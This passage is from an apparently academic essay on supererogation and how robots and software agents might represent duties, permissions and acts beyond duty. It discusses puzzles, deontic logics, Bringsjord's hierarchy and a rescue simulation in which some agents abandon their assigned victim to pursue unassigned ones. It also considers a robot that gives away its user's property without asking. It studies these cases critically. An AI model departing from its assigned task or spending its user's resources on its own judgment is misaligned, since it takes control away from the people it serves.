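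Horton's solution is that willingness to make the sacrifice changes the duty. Someone willing to lose his arms to save one child can't use their loss as an excuse, so he must save both children. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, points out that nobody would then go beyond duty by making a sacrifice for others, since anyone who makes one was willing to. It would also be odd if two people both kept their arms and only the one who had been willing to lose them had done wrong.

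Pummer instead rejects Horton's principle, using a more extreme case. One button saves a hundred children, and another saves the same hundred and a further child's foot. Pressing either will make you die in agony. You may press neither, but it seems wrong to press the first when the second requires no greater sacrifice. Horton's principle absurdly implies that if you aren't going to save the foot, you must let the hundred children die.

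Pummer thinks the rescuer ought to save both children or neither, but that if she isn't going to save both, she may save one or neither. This permission is conditional, so saving only one is still wrong. If there are three children and saving one, two or all three requires the same sacrifice, a rescuer who won't save all three may save two or none, but not just one.

Even a fixed pair of numbers for each act is not always enough. In a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, which Muñoz adapts, you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and come across someone you can save only by losing your arms. You may do nothing rather than save them, and you may break your promise in order to save them. But you may not break your promise in order to do nothing. If doing nothing always had a prerogative of 10, you would also be excused for missing lunch to do nothing. Muñoz answers that an act's prerogative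 depends on what the act is compared with. Doing nothing spares you a terrible injury compared with the rescue, but it spares you no injury compared with lunch. A designer would therefore have to record, for each pair of options, how much greater a sacrifice one requires than the other.

### A logic with two kinds of reasons

Some logicians have built the distinction into *default logic*, which draws conclusions from reasons that other reasons can override. In *Formalizing Reasons, Oughts, and Requirements*, Mullins (2021) starts from a model in which every reason creates a requirement unless another reason defeats or matches it. That model does not handle supererogation well, so he adds reasons that can justify an act but not require it. In the revised model, what an agent must do depends on the best requiring reasons, and what she ought to do depends on the best justifying ones.

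Knoks and Streit argue that Mullins's model gives justifying reasons too little influence over requirements. Suppose Alice and Bob are trapped, and you can save either one without any sacrifice, but you would lose your legs if you saved both. Intuitively, you must save at least one of them but need not save both. In Mullins's model, if the requiring reasons are to save Alice and to save Bob, you must save both and lose your legs.

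Knoks and Streit let both kinds of reason compete from the start. In their version of Horton's problem, saving either person costs you your legs, and saving both costs no more. The requiring reasons are to save Alice and to save Bob, and the purely justifying reason is to keep your legs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the reasons in order of priority. If their weights don't settle the order, try every possible one.
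2. For each order, go down the list and accept every reason that is compatible with the facts and with the reasons already accepted.
3. Repeat this with some or all of the purely justifying reasons left out.
4. Whatever follows from at least one of the resulting sets is permitted, and whatever follows from all of them is required.

What you *ought* to do is whatever follows from every set built from the requiring reasons alone.

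If saving Alice or saving Bob comes first, you lose your legs but can still save the other person, so you save both. If keeping your legs comes first, you can save neither. These are the only two results, so you may save both or neither, but not exactly one. You ought to save both. If only Alice is trapped, the possible results are saving her or keeping your legs, and either is permitted.

The logic also handles conditional advice by treating the condition as a fact. Adding "you will not save both" produces three results: saving Alice, saving Bob and saving neither. Saving only one is therefore permitted on that condition, as Pummer holds.

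Knoks and Streit criticise McNamara's DWE for assuming that any world better than an acceptable one is also acceptable. This assumption would make saving only one person permissible. A modeller can avoid this result by excluding the worlds where only one person is saved by hand, as with the €10,000 donation. The default logic instead derives the exclusion from the reasons.

In the care-home example, this approach relies on treating the time a visit takes as a burden on the robot, if a robot can be burdened at all. If the robot has requiring reasons to tell the resident about lunch and to visit her, and a purely justifying reason to save the ten minutes a visit takes, the logic implies that it must tell her, ought to visit her and may skip the visit, as the nurse said. But if the ten minutes matter because other residents are waiting, the reason to save them is presumably a requiring one,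 since it concerns other people's needs. The robot then still may visit, but it no longer follows that it ought to.

On a quiet morning, when the ten minutes matter to nobody, no reason opposes the visit, so the logic makes it a duty. This conflicts with the original example, in which a text was acceptable even though the robot had nothing more urgent to do. A designer could avoid the conflict by treating the reason to visit as "merely commendatory", meaning that it recommends the visit but never requires it. Muñoz reports the standard objection that explaining supererogation this way would permit people to let others die even when saving them requires almost no sacrifice. A designer might reply that only small benefits, like a friendlier way of hearing about lunch, give reasons of this kind. That seems reasonable, but somebody would have to decide which benefits are small.

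### A rule against waste

A designer who wants a simpler method might keep two numbers for each act, the good it does and the sacrifice it requires, and forbid any act when another would do more good with no greater sacrifice. This rule solves the basic version of Horton's problem without a threshold or a way of weighing the rescuer's arms against the children's lives. It forbids saving one child when both can be saved, permits saving one when only one can be saved, and always permits saving nobody, since that requires less sacrifice.

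Pummer and Horton have used a similar premise about charity, that it is wrong to do much less good when one could do much more at no extra cost and all else is equal. Pummer notes that some non-consequentialists dispute even this.

The rule has a gap because it permits an act even when a much better one costs slightly more. In the donation example from Wessels, it permits the €10,000 gift because saving the 99 extra people would cost another €50.

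Trivial differences in cost can add up, so ignoring them does not solve the problem. Wessels imagines that a gift of €10,000 saves a hundred lives and every further €50 saves another hundred, so that €50,000 saves 80,100. If each extra €50 is too small to refuse, a donor who was willing to give €10,000 has to give €50,000. A fixed limit on sacrifice would prevent this, but she rejects such limits because one more moment of pain might always save a great many people. She suggests a "bulk discount" instead, under which the more someone has already given, the less extra they can be required to give for the same benefit. A donor at €10,000 might have to add €50, while one at €11,000 would have to add only €25. Wessels concedes that the demands could still grow without limit, though more slowly.

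The rule also sets no minimum for the good a robot must do. Telling nobody about lunch takes the robot no time, so any alternative that does more good also takes more time, and the rule permits telling nobody. A designer would have to either add a separate duty to tell the resident or specify how much good the robot may forgo to avoid a given burden. Wessels's theory takes the second approach, comparing acts in pairs by the good gained and the burden on the agent, but it leaves open how to measure the trade-off.

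### When a new option makes an act optional

In Horton's problem, an extra option makes a permitted act wrong, whereas *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a self-driving car case in which an extra option makes a required act supererogatory. In a simulation, the car is in a one-way tunnel and can either drive straight on, killing three pedestrians, or swerve sharply into the wall, probably killing its passenger. Suppose people judge that it should swerve, but a real tunnel turns out to be wide enough for the car to slide along the wall instead, which might injure the passenger and seriously injure the nearest pedestrian.

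Szabo and Modgil hold that the sharp swerve is still the best option for a utilitarian but is no longer strictly required, because another choice is now acceptable. It isn't obvious that a utilitarian would prefer a probable death to possible injuries. But if the swerve does more good, comparing the options in pairs can explain why it is no longer required. The swerve saves three lives compared with driving on, which may be enough to make it a duty despite the danger to the passenger, but it spares a pedestrian only an injury compared with sliding, which may not be enough to make it a duty.

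Their own proposal is to change how much weight the car gives to utilitarianism. They work with *moral credences*, weights that represent how much support each ethical theory has among a group of people. They suggest that the new option should lower the credence of the utilitarian verdict on swerving. They don't give numbers for the tunnel, but they do for a firefighting robot with too little computing power to predict consequences well. For saving a hospital's insulin, utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6 and a rule-based theory with 0.4. They multiply the first by 0.1, for unreliability, and the second by 1, which gives 0.06 and 0.4. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become about 0.13 and 0.87.

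Szabo and Modgil then multiply each theory's score for an act by the adjusted credence in that theory, add the results and rank the acts by their totals. Lowering a credence can change which act comes first, but the ranking has no way to mark the best act as optional. If the sharp swerve still has the highest total, a car that always picks the top-ranked act will swerve, just as it would if swerving were its duty.

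## How robots and software agents have been given these categories

Some designers of moral machines include supererogation as a separate category. Others include only duties and permissions, and any good optional act results from how the machine chooses among permitted acts.

### Bringsjord's ethical hierarchy

In 2015, Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, introduced an ethical hierarchy for robots and humans. He arrived at it by asking whether robots can be more moral than humans. That question requires a scale that extends beyond obligation, because an agent may do everything required of it and still do less than a hero.

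Lecture slides by Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, show seven levels. The examples in this table come from the care home, not from the slides.

| Level | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Heroic | Supererogatory | Stops a runaway laundry trolley with its own body to protect a resident |
| Civil | Supererogatory | Wishes the resident a pleasant lunch |
| Obligatory | | Tells her that lunch has moved |
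| Morally neutral | | Shows a blue light instead of a green one |
| Forbidden | | Tells nobody |
| Uncivil | Suberogatory | Answers an anxious resident curtly |
| Deviltry | Suberogatory | Torments her for fun |

Bringsjord's example of a civil act is wishing a salesperson a nice day after buying a cup of coffee, and his example of a heroic act is running into a burning building to try to save someone. In the hierarchy, small favours are therefore supererogatory, but at a lower grade than great sacrifices.

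Bringsjord calls the vast majority of deontic logics "morally inexpressive" because they recognize only the obligatory, the permissible and the forbidden. This fairly describes SDL but not DWE, which ranks the acceptable options. His phrase "the vast majority" allows for such exceptions. The hierarchy is not yet a finished logic. Bringsjord says a full specification would need a systematic account of intrinsic value, and he follows Leibniz and Chisholm in holding that any deontic logic without one is incomplete.

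The care-home robot's three methods are hard to place on these levels. Phoning and visiting would presumably both be civil, so the hierarchy would not rank a visit above a call. Texting has no obvious level. It isn't obligatory, because the robot may phone instead, and it isn't neutral, because it gets the news to the resident. It also can't be civil if it is the least the robot may do.

Bringsjord's two lowest levels divide suberogatory acts into those done in bad faith and deviltry, and he suggests that robots capable of them could be useful in espionage. Suberogatory acts are permitted by definition, but no sensible morality would permit deviltry. These two levels seem to measure how bad an act is, whereas "obligatory" and "forbidden" concern what an agent must or must not do. A designer who used the hierarchy unchanged could not infer from the label "suberogatory" that the robot was allowed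 to do the act.

In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) treat legal obligations as the weakest kind of moral obligation and place them just before ethical ones in the hierarchy. A robot that only obeys the law would therefore fall short of its ethical duties, and further short of supererogation. Bringsjord et al. also want machines to behave ethically where local law departs widely from standard ethical theories.

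### A robot that dives in front of a car

Bringsjord's laboratory has built a small demonstration of heroic supererogation. A miniature self-driving car is heading for a figure of Bert, the *Sesame Street* character. A Nao, a small humanoid robot, is on a table above and can save Bert by diving into the car's path, sacrificing itself.

The slides by Bringsjord and Giancola give the formulas that the robot reasons from. Apart from a statement about the order of two moments in time, there are three premises:

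1. The robot knows that the payoff of not diving is below a certain threshold.
2. The robot knows that the payoff of diving is above the threshold.
3. The robot knows that it is not obliged to dive on the ground that not diving falls below the threshold.

An automated theorem prover then derives that the robot knows diving is supererogatory at the higher grade (labeled SUP2 in the slides), that it intends to dive, and that it dives.

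Much of the argument depends on the third premise, in which the designer tells the robot in advance that the dive is optional. The robot does not work this out by weighing its own destruction against Bert's life. The sacrifice doesn't appear in the premises at all, unless the designer has already subtracted it from the payoff of diving. It is therefore hard to see what in the formulas distinguishes a heroic act from a civil one, since a favour that takes little effort could also raise the payoff from below the threshold to above it.

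The rule can misclassify the care-home robot's text message. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and "not texting" means telling nobody, so not texting has a payoff of 0 and texting has a payoff of 1. The robot is not obliged to text, because it could phone. All three premises are true with "text" in place of "dive", so if the rule applies to every action, the robot will class an ordinary text as heroic. Chisholm's definition of supererogation had a similar fault. Both go wrong because they give a single value to *not* doing something, although a robot that doesn't text could phone, visit or do nothing.

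The derivation also goes straight from "this is supererogatory" to "I intend to do it". A robot that reasons this way will always do the optional act, just as it would if the act were a duty. The label might still be useful afterwards, since the robot could report that nobody had required it to dive. But the robot has no procedure for deciding whether to do an optional act.

The dive's grade is also unsettled. The slides put the Nao's dive at the higher grade of supererogation. But when Bringsjord introduced the hierarchy, he put an imaginary robot's rescue at the lower grade, although he said a human's would clearly belong at the higher one. He based this on the difference between having information available for reasoning and having subjective experience. A designer using the two grades would need a rule for whether subjective experience affects the grade, and the premises about payoffs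 don't include one.

The laboratory's wider design could cause a robot to overlook smaller favours. Bringsjord and Giancola describe a stack of reasoning systems, from fast and shallow to slow and powerful. The fast layer checks whether a situation calls for ethical reasoning. If it does, the next layer looks for a similar case that the robot has already decided. If that yields no confident answer, the robot uses a logic of knowledge, belief and obligation, and then a version that also handles statements about what would have happened. The fast layer would presumably flag a child in front of a car, but it might not flag a resident who would rather hear about lunch in person, in which case the robot would never consider whether a visit was better.

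The design also includes an "ethical substrate", a layer of software between the robot's higher-level programs and its sensors and motors. Every plan has to pass through this layer, so nobody can remove the robot's ethics by deleting one program. Vetting plans is well suited to enforcing prohibitions. It is less useful for supererogation, because the layer can approve a visit to the resident but can't make the planning software generate one.

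### Duties for self-driving cars

A second demonstration from the same laboratory replaces the Nao with another miniature car. This car saves Bert by bumping the oncoming car slightly off its path, which Bringsjord's group counts as meeting an obligation. The obvious difference is that the rescuing car risks only a slight crash, whereas the Nao gives up its existence. That would fit the popular view that an agent's own sacrifice makes a good act optional, though the formulas for the dive do not express it.

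The group advised car manufacturers to build vehicles that meet their obligations, but did not advise them to build heroic ones. Its main worry was that manufacturers would choose utilitarianism, which critics have long thought too demanding because it always requires the best act. A utilitarian who goes out shopping would have to stop to donate to a famine charity, then to help a beggar, then to volunteer at a shelter, and would never get the shopping done because there is always something better to do.

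A utilitarian car would have the same difficulty with its passengers' errands. Bringsjord's group expects the problem to be much worse for millions of connected cars, which could share what they perceive and find far more chances to do good than any human driver. A car might not take a passenger to the supermarket if it could do more good elsewhere. The group did not solve this problem, but Bringsjord thinks the hierarchy would be a better foundation than utilitarianism.

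The hierarchy would let a designer specify that taking the passenger to the supermarket is the car's duty and that most of the other good it could do is optional. But a car that reasons like the Nao would class a detour to help a stranger as supererogatory, form the intention to make it, and drive away from the supermarket. The designer therefore also has to specify how much optional good the car may do when this inconveniences the passenger.

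### Permission to sacrifice oneself

The group has a separate model of self-sacrifice, based on the *doctrine of double effect*. This traditional principle covers acts with both good and bad effects, such as killing an attacker in self-defence. Roughly, it permits such an act if the good effects are large enough and the bad ones are neither intended nor a means to the good ones.

The standard version has trouble with Urmson's soldier. His body shields the others by absorbing the blast, so the harm to him looks like the means by which he saves them. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, set out a modified version with an exception for such cases. An act complies with it if:

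1. the agent believes that the act is not forbidden, meaning that it is morally neutral or higher in the hierarchy,
2. the agent believes that the net good exceeds some fixed positive amount,
3. the agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones,
4. the agent does not use the bad effects as a means to the good ones, unless it knows that they fall only on itself, and
5. if there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have had to act.

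The exception in the fourth condition lets the soldier use his own body as a shield but not a comrade's. It is less clear whether he passes the third condition. Some people think anyone who uses a harm as a means also intends it, and on that view the third condition still excludes him. A defender could reply that the soldier intends his body to stop the blast but doesn't intend to die.

Even if the soldier passes, this shows only that his act is permissible. The modified doctrine has no condition about whether he had a duty to jump or how his act compares with the least he could have done. The old complaint that "permissible" is an inadequate description of his act still applies. A designer could add the missing information by checking separately whether he had a duty to jump and whether a less good act was also permitted.

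The first condition leaves no room for suberogation. It equates "not forbidden" with "neutral or better", so an act that is bad but permitted fails the condition just as a forbidden act does. Suppose a nurse has to be curt with one resident to reach another who has fallen. If the hierarchy classes the curt answer as uncivil, the doctrine cannot excuse her. The hierarchy would have to class the answer as neutral in these circumstances, which is sensible but means that someone has done the moral reasoning before the doctrine applies.

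To use the exception for self-sacrifice, a robot must also know that the harm will fall on itself. Philosophers call this kind of belief *de se*. A robot might know from a floor plan that a falling shelf will crush unit 7 without knowing that it *is* unit 7. Govindarajulu and colleagues list the ability to represent *de se* beliefs as a requirement for any logic of this kind.

Their reasoning software alternates between two kinds of inference. It first replaces every statement about what someone believes or ought to do with a placeholder and runs an ordinary theorem prover on the result. If this doesn't prove the goal, the software applies special rules for beliefs and obligations, adds whatever follows, and tries again. It stops when it finds a proof or has nothing left to add. The prover is open-source, and the group has released code for the model of self-sacrifice.

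The algorithm they describe covers only a smaller logic, with operators for belief, obligation and goals. It omits *de se* beliefs, so it can't express the exception that lets an agent sacrifice itself. Its one rule for deriving goals is that if an agent believes it ought to do something in certain circumstances, and that those circumstances hold, then doing it becomes a goal. No rule turns a belief that something would be good but optional into a goal. An agent limited to this logic could therefore derive the goal of telling the resident about lunch, but not the goal of visiting her.

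Bringsjord and colleagues have used the original doctrine in two simulations of software that guards guns. In one, the software locks a gunman's weapon, and in the other it lets police shoot him to save four officers. On a laptop, the prover took less than a second to show that the software must lock the gun in the first case and three seconds to show that it must not in the second. The simulations are evidence that a machine can apply such a principle quickly once somebody has written the situation in logic. They don't test the supererogatory levels, because the software only has to establish whether an act is forbidden or permissible.

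### Norms that depend on context

Scheutz and Arnold (2016), in *Feats without Heroes*, propose a simpler format for norms, and they do not report an implementation. Each norm has the form

C → {¬}{O, P}{α, σ}

where C is a context, O means "obligatory", P means "permitted", α is an action and σ is a state of affairs. The negation sign ¬ is optional. A norm can therefore state that in a given context an action or state is obligatory, permitted, not obligatory or not permitted.

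Separating actions from states is useful, because one state can often be brought about in several ways. Scheutz and Arnold give the example of a duty to keep a patient from extreme distress, which a robot might fulfil with medication or with comforting words. For the care-home robot, a designer could write the following norms for the context in which lunch has moved:

- O(the resident knows the new time)
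- P(the robot texts her)
- P(the robot phones her)
- P(the robot visits her)
- ¬O(the robot visits her)

These norms correctly describe the robot's duty and its freedom to choose a method. But as in SDL, the last two would also be true of showing a blue light, so the format can mark a good act as optional but not as good. It also cannot distinguish a curt answer from a polite one if both are permitted.

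The format does let a designer give obligations different weights, which Scheutz and Arnold need for hard cases. In one of their cases, a resident writhing in pain asks a robot for a painkiller a few hours early. The robot may not give medication without a doctor's consent. The doctor has said that an early dose would do no harm, but has left for two hours without authorising one. The duty to relieve the pain conflicts with the rule about consent, and the robot needs a way to determine which is more important.

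Weights can't make an act supererogatory, though. If the visit were an obligation with a very low weight, it would become a duty on a quiet morning, when nothing outweighed it, as it did in the default logic of Knoks and Streit.

A better approach is to use utility. Scheutz and Arnold want robots to combine norms with estimates of the likely benefits and burdens of each action. A robot could use the norms to find the permitted actions and the estimates to rank them. If the visit and the text are both permitted and the visit ranks higher, the visit is beyond the call in McNamara's sense. The designer could define the category from the norms and estimates without adding a new operator, but would still have to decide how to count the burdens on the robot itself.

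Scheutz and Arnold find Bringsjord's hierarchy helpful for separating human heroism from the norms that robots should follow, and they doubt that a robot's feats are heroic. But they object that the hierarchy relies too much on fixed duties to adapt to the emergencies they describe. They prefer a hybrid design that combines general principles with patterns of behaviour learned from experience. Their own norms would also need something like this, because somebody has to write the contexts in advance. Szabo and Modgil note that some rule-based theories perform poorly in novel situations.

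### Rescuing people whom nobody assigned

A recent experiment tests software agents that can do more good than their instructions require. In *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo simulate a rescue vehicle whose user has told it to save one particular victim. It may come across other victims on the way. They use the term "opportunistic rescue" rather than "supererogation", but an unassigned victim is a natural test case for supererogation.

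The simulated world is a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones and a safe haven in one corner. The vehicle can carry two people at a time. It has to pick up each victim within 45 units of time, and a rescue counts only when it delivers the victim to the haven. The vehicle can enter a hazard zone, but doing so violates a norm.

Five agents each ran through the same 1,000 random scenarios. They plan the same way and begin with the same assigned task, but differ in the conditions under which they will change the plan as they go.

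| Agent | May save unassigned victims | Avoids hazards as a norm | Checks that it can still save the assigned victim | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

These percentages are for a version of the task in which hazards do not slow the vehicle down. In another version, moving into a hazard cell took six units of time instead of one. The amoral agent saved the assigned victim in only 72.6% of those scenarios, because its short cuts through the hazards were now slow. The deontic agent saved the victim in 81.3% and the dutiful agent in 81.2%. In both versions, the three agents that treat hazard avoidance as a norm never entered a hazard zone.

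The differences show in an example where a vehicle is assigned to rescue John. The utilitarian agent detects Sheila nearby, goes to her first, and does not reach John in time. The utilitarian-deontic agent does the same but takes a route that avoids the hazards. The dutiful agent predicts that it would lose John by going to Sheila, so it saves John first and then goes back for a third victim, Max.

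When hazards caused no delay, the dutiful agent saved an average of 1.540 victims per scenario and the utilitarian-deontic agent saved 1.361. Subtracting the assigned victims leaves about 0.73 unassigned victims for the dutiful agent and 0.85 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. The utilitarian-deontic agent saved more unassigned victims, but it saved so many fewer assigned victims that its total was lower.

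This is not strong evidence against utilitarianism, because the agents with a utilitarian component look only a short way ahead. They score a situation by adding 100 for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracting 100 for each death and further amounts for time and exposure to hazards. Before a detour, they compare the current score with the score just after picking up the extra victim. If Sheila is five safe moves away, collecting her adds 50 and subtracts 5, so the agent goes. John's death would subtract 100, but the comparison leaves it out if it happens after Sheila is on board. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead might have rejected the detour.

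The dutiful agent accepts a detour only if the detour breaks no norm, raises the score, and leaves enough time to reach the assigned victim. This is a workable rule for going beyond an assignment because it doesn't let extra good deeds endanger the assigned task. A care-home robot with the same rule could stop to pick up a resident's glasses if it could still tell everyone about lunch before noon.

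However, the dutiful agent does not record that the extra rescue is optional. It makes the detour whenever the conditions hold, and only a limit of one extra rescue per mission excuses it from further good deeds. The authors set this limit as a policy, and it applies no matter how demanding another rescue would be.

It is also debatable whether an extra rescue goes beyond duty. The user didn't ask for it, and no norm in the simulation requires it. But most people would say that a driver with an empty seat has a duty to pick up a dying person a few metres away if nobody else will suffer for it. The paper describes its subject as conflict between obedience and moral obligations that arise along the way, but it also calls opportunistic acts "morally desirable". The agent would behave the same way on either reading, so its behaviour can't show which is right.

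The design also counts the assigned task as either done or not done, a limit that matters more in a care home than in a disaster. A text and a visit would both count as telling the resident, so the rule that protects the assignment would treat them alike. The dutiful agent can add a good deed to its duty, but it would prefer a better way of doing the duty itself only if a designer changed the scoring.

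### Separate ratings for goodness and pressure

Language models learn from examples, so a designer can also store these distinctions in a dataset's labels. Social Chemistry 101, a 2020 dataset of everyday social rules, was an early attempt. It has separate labels for how good or bad an action is and how much social pressure people feel to do or avoid it. One of the pressure labels is "discretionary", so an action can be labeled good and discretionary, which is close to supererogatory, or bad and discretionary, which is close to suberogatory.

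For the care-home robot, visiting the resident might be good and discretionary, while telling her about lunch by some method would be good and subject to strong pressure. A single scale from bad to good would not show this difference. However, the two ratings do not show which method is the minimum, and social pressure is only a rough guide to duty. People can feel strong pressure to dress smartly for a wedding when they have no duty to, and may feel none to check that a quiet resident has understood a message, even when checking is part of their job.

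## Whether a robot can go beyond its duty

Bringsjord's software classifies the Nao's dive in front of a miniature car as supererogatory. There is a simple argument that no robot's act can be supererogatory. People have no duty to throw themselves in front of cars because the sacrifice would be too great, but a robot has no life or plans of its own to lose and feels no pain.

### The argument from cost

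The materials for this argument are in *Feats without Heroes*, where Scheutz and Arnold describe several robots that could do good by damaging or destroying themselves:

- A robot is repairing a road with a jackhammer when a child runs after a ball, into the path of a car that can't stop in time.
- A domestic robot needs to recharge overnight. Its owner, who has insomnia and severe depression, asks it to sit by the bed instead, so as not to "feel alone" or "do something stupid". Staying will damage the robot's battery.
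- A companion robot is on a shopping trip with its user when a frail stranger falls onto the subway track, two minutes before a train is due. The robot jumps down, lifts the stranger to safety and prepares to slide along the rail when the braking train hits it.

A human road worker who risked her life for the child would probably count as a hero. If she put her body in front of the car, people might find her sacrifice regrettable as well as noble, because her family depended on her. The robot may have no relationships, no capacity to suffer and no personal stake in surviving, so Scheutz and Arnold suggest that anything it can physically do to help the child might be the correct action. That could include removing one of its limbs to use as a tool, or continuing to work while the car crushes most of it.

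They ask whether such a robot could ever go "above and beyond", but they leave the question open and treat it as secondary to finding the best action. In his philosophy doctoral thesis, *The possibilities of machine morality*, Pengelly (2023) argues that human limits determine what people can reasonably expect of one another, and that supererogation doesn't easily extend to machines, which don't share those limits.

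In steps, the argument from cost runs as follows:

1. An agent must do the best thing it can, unless that would cost the agent too much.
2. Nothing a robot does costs the robot anything.
3. So a robot must always do the best thing it can.
4. An act that an agent must do is not beyond its duty.
5. So no robot's act is beyond its duty.

Muñoz's test gives the same result. With the weights used earlier, the human rescuer may save nobody only because she has a prerogative of 10 to keep her arms. A robot that would lose both arms has a prerogative of 0, so the weight of 5 for saving one child exceeds the weight of 1 for saving nobody, and the robot must save the child. If all the robot's prerogatives are 0, the test permits only the option with the most reason for it, or any option tied for the most. That is perfectionism, so a philosopher could reject perfectionism for people and still accept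 it for robots.

The argument can deny supererogation to robots without also denying it to people who love helping others. *Supererogation, Optionality and Cost* (Benn 2017) discusses a volunteer who is happier working in a soup kitchen than staying at home in pyjamas, and so seems to sacrifice nothing. Benn proposes setting aside the pleasure of doing good and asking what the work would take from someone with the volunteer's other tastes but only a minimal concern for morality. Such a person would miss the evening at home, so the volunteer does give something up. A robot with no tastes of its own gives up nothing by this test.

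### Costs to other people

The second premise is false of any robot that can suffer or has projects of its own. Even if no robot is like that, people can lose a great deal when one is wrecked.

In the bedside case, a damaged battery could leave the robot less able to help the next day. Scheutz and Arnold suggest that the robot might count as a loss only the good that a quick replacement couldn't do. The loss is small if a new robot arrives by breakfast, and much larger if the owner relies on this one and has to wait a month. But the owner is also the person who benefits, and has asked the robot to stay. In the subway case, a stranger benefits, while the user may lose the companion whose main job was to get her home safely. In Szabo and Modgil's example, a self-driving car endangers its passenger by swerving to save pedestrians.

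These losses can make a good act wrong, but they don't obviously make it optional. Other people's needs are reasons that can create a duty, as they were when the care-home robot had other residents to visit. Perhaps the robot must stay on the platform if losing it would leave its user in serious danger, but it must jump if she would only have to take a taxi. It has a free choice only if the reasons on each side are equally strong.

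The user's own prerogatives are more promising. Suppose she depends on the robot as someone else might depend on a wheelchair, and has no duty to sacrifice it for a stranger. A robot acting on her behalf might then be free to stay where it is, because she would have been free to keep it there. But if she tells it to jump, she is the one who makes the sacrifice and goes beyond duty. If it jumps without asking, it gives away something that belonged to her, like a butler who makes a generous donation from his employer's account. Many people would say that nobody may put a robot before a human life, so this argument is easier to accept for a robot that spends its user's afternoon carrying other shoppers' bags than for the one in the subway case.

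### Other limits on duty

The first premise treats sacrifice by the agent as the only limit on duty. Rawls, whom Benn quotes, similarly held that people are released from the duty to do good acts "when the cost to ourselves is considerable". But the premise also implies that an agent must do whatever is morally better if it requires no extra sacrifice, which Benn points out is controversial.

Benn tests the idea on an example from Horgan and Timmons, who think that an act can go beyond duty without requiring any sacrifice. Olivia has a spare ticket to a baseball game and could offer it to her neighbour Mary, a fan whose husband has recently died. In Benn's simplified version, Olivia finds a ticket that she can't use and whose owner she can't trace, with a bin on her right and Mary on her left. Benn denies that giving Mary the ticket is supererogatory, but she thinks Olivia is permitted to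 put it in the bin.

Benn can say both because she uses cost to define what is optional, without assuming that it determines what is required. She defines the *bare minimum* as the permitted act, or acts, that cost the agent least. A permitted act is optional, in the sense that matters for supererogation, if it costs the agent more than the bare minimum or risks doing so. One of her examples is close to the care-home case. Someone has to break bad news and may do it by email, which is easier, or in person, which would be kinder but very hard for her. Telling the news in person exceeds her duty because it costs her more.

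If a text and a visit both cost the robot nothing, both are the bare minimum on this definition, so the visit can't be supererogatory. But it doesn't become a duty either. Benn's view and the argument from cost therefore both imply that the robot can't go beyond its duty, but they lead to different designs. On Benn's view, the robot may still text the resident, even though a visit would be better.

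Other definitions don't mention cost. Archer and Ware (2017) report in *Aesthetic Supererogation* that philosophers generally agree an act is supererogatory if it is optional and morally better than the minimum that morality demands, though some add that it must deserve praise. The definition of "beyond the call" in DWE is similar. If texting is acceptable, the robot's visit passes both tests. But it is hard to say why texting is acceptable when a visit would cost the robot nothing. As Benn notes, McNamara doesn't say what his minimum should be based on.

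One possible basis is what other people can demand. Archer and Ware trace this idea to Urmson and John Stuart Mill, who thought that a duty is something a person may rightfully be compelled to do. The resident can fairly demand that somebody tell her when lunch is. She may not be entitled to demand a personal visit. If she isn't, the visit goes beyond duty, even for a robot that has nothing to lose.

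A defender of the argument from cost could answer that the only reason residents can't demand visits from nurses is that nurses are busy and get tired, and that an idle robot has no such excuse. This would be a good reply if workload were the only reason, but what a resident can demand also depends on what the home has undertaken to provide. A home that promised to keep her informed hasn't thereby promised her company. McElwee (2023), in *Going above and beyond*, similarly looks for the limit of duty in what it means for an act to be required. As its name suggests, his Critical Reaction Account connects what is required with when criticism is appropriate. On a theory of this kind, showing that an act wouldn't burden the robot isn't enough to show that the robot must do it.

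The connection between duty and blame could also imply that a robot cannot go beyond its duty, because it has none. Darwall holds that any wrong act would be blameworthy without an excuse. If he is right, and nothing a robot does can be blameworthy, then nothing it does is wrong, so it has no duties.

Limited authority can also keep a robot from going beyond its duty. A robot usually works for somebody, and its instructions can forbid a good act that nobody requested. If the care home bans robots from residents' rooms, the visit breaks a rule even if it would please the resident. The elder-care robot that may not give a painkiller without a doctor's consent is in a similar position. These cases count against the first premise because the robot would lose nothing by doing the good act, yet has no duty to do it. But they aren't examples of supererogation, because a forbidden act can't go beyond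 duty.

A robot can go beyond its duty only if whoever is in charge permits the good act without ordering it. A care home might have sensible reasons to let a robot visit residents without requiring it to. A nurse can then send the robot elsewhere at any moment without making it fail in a duty, and a resident who prefers to be left alone doesn't have to be treated as an exception.

But authority can't be the only limit. Scheutz and Arnold borrow the Confucian philosopher Mencius's example of a child standing at the edge of a well. A robot that could keep the child safe shouldn't pass by just because its instructions don't cover wells. The home's permission to skip a visit is reasonable partly because little is at stake.

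### The argument from motive

The philosopher David Heyd holds that a supererogatory act requires an altruistic intention to benefit someone else. If robots can't have such intentions, none of their acts can be supererogatory, regardless of how much sacrifice the acts involve or who makes it.

Archer (2013), in *Supererogation and The Intentions of The Agent*, accepts part of Heyd's case. Supererogatory acts are supposed to have moral merit, and a donor who sends money to a charity by mistake has earned none. A condition about intentions excludes such accidents and is less strict than a condition about motives. In an example from Sheldon Peterfreund, two doctors go to a plague city, one to help the sick and the other for the adventure. Peterfreund counts only the first doctor's act as supererogatory. Archer would count both if both doctors intend to treat the sick, because he thinks motives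 affect our judgment of the doctor, not of the act.

He supports this with a real subway rescue. In 2007, Wesley Autrey jumped onto the tracks in New York and held a fallen man down while a train came to a stop above them. The mayor said this went beyond the call of duty, and mentioned Autrey's intention but not his motive. If only intentions matter, the condition is easier for a robot to meet, because it is more plausible that a machine has the goal of saving a passenger than that it feels compassion for one.

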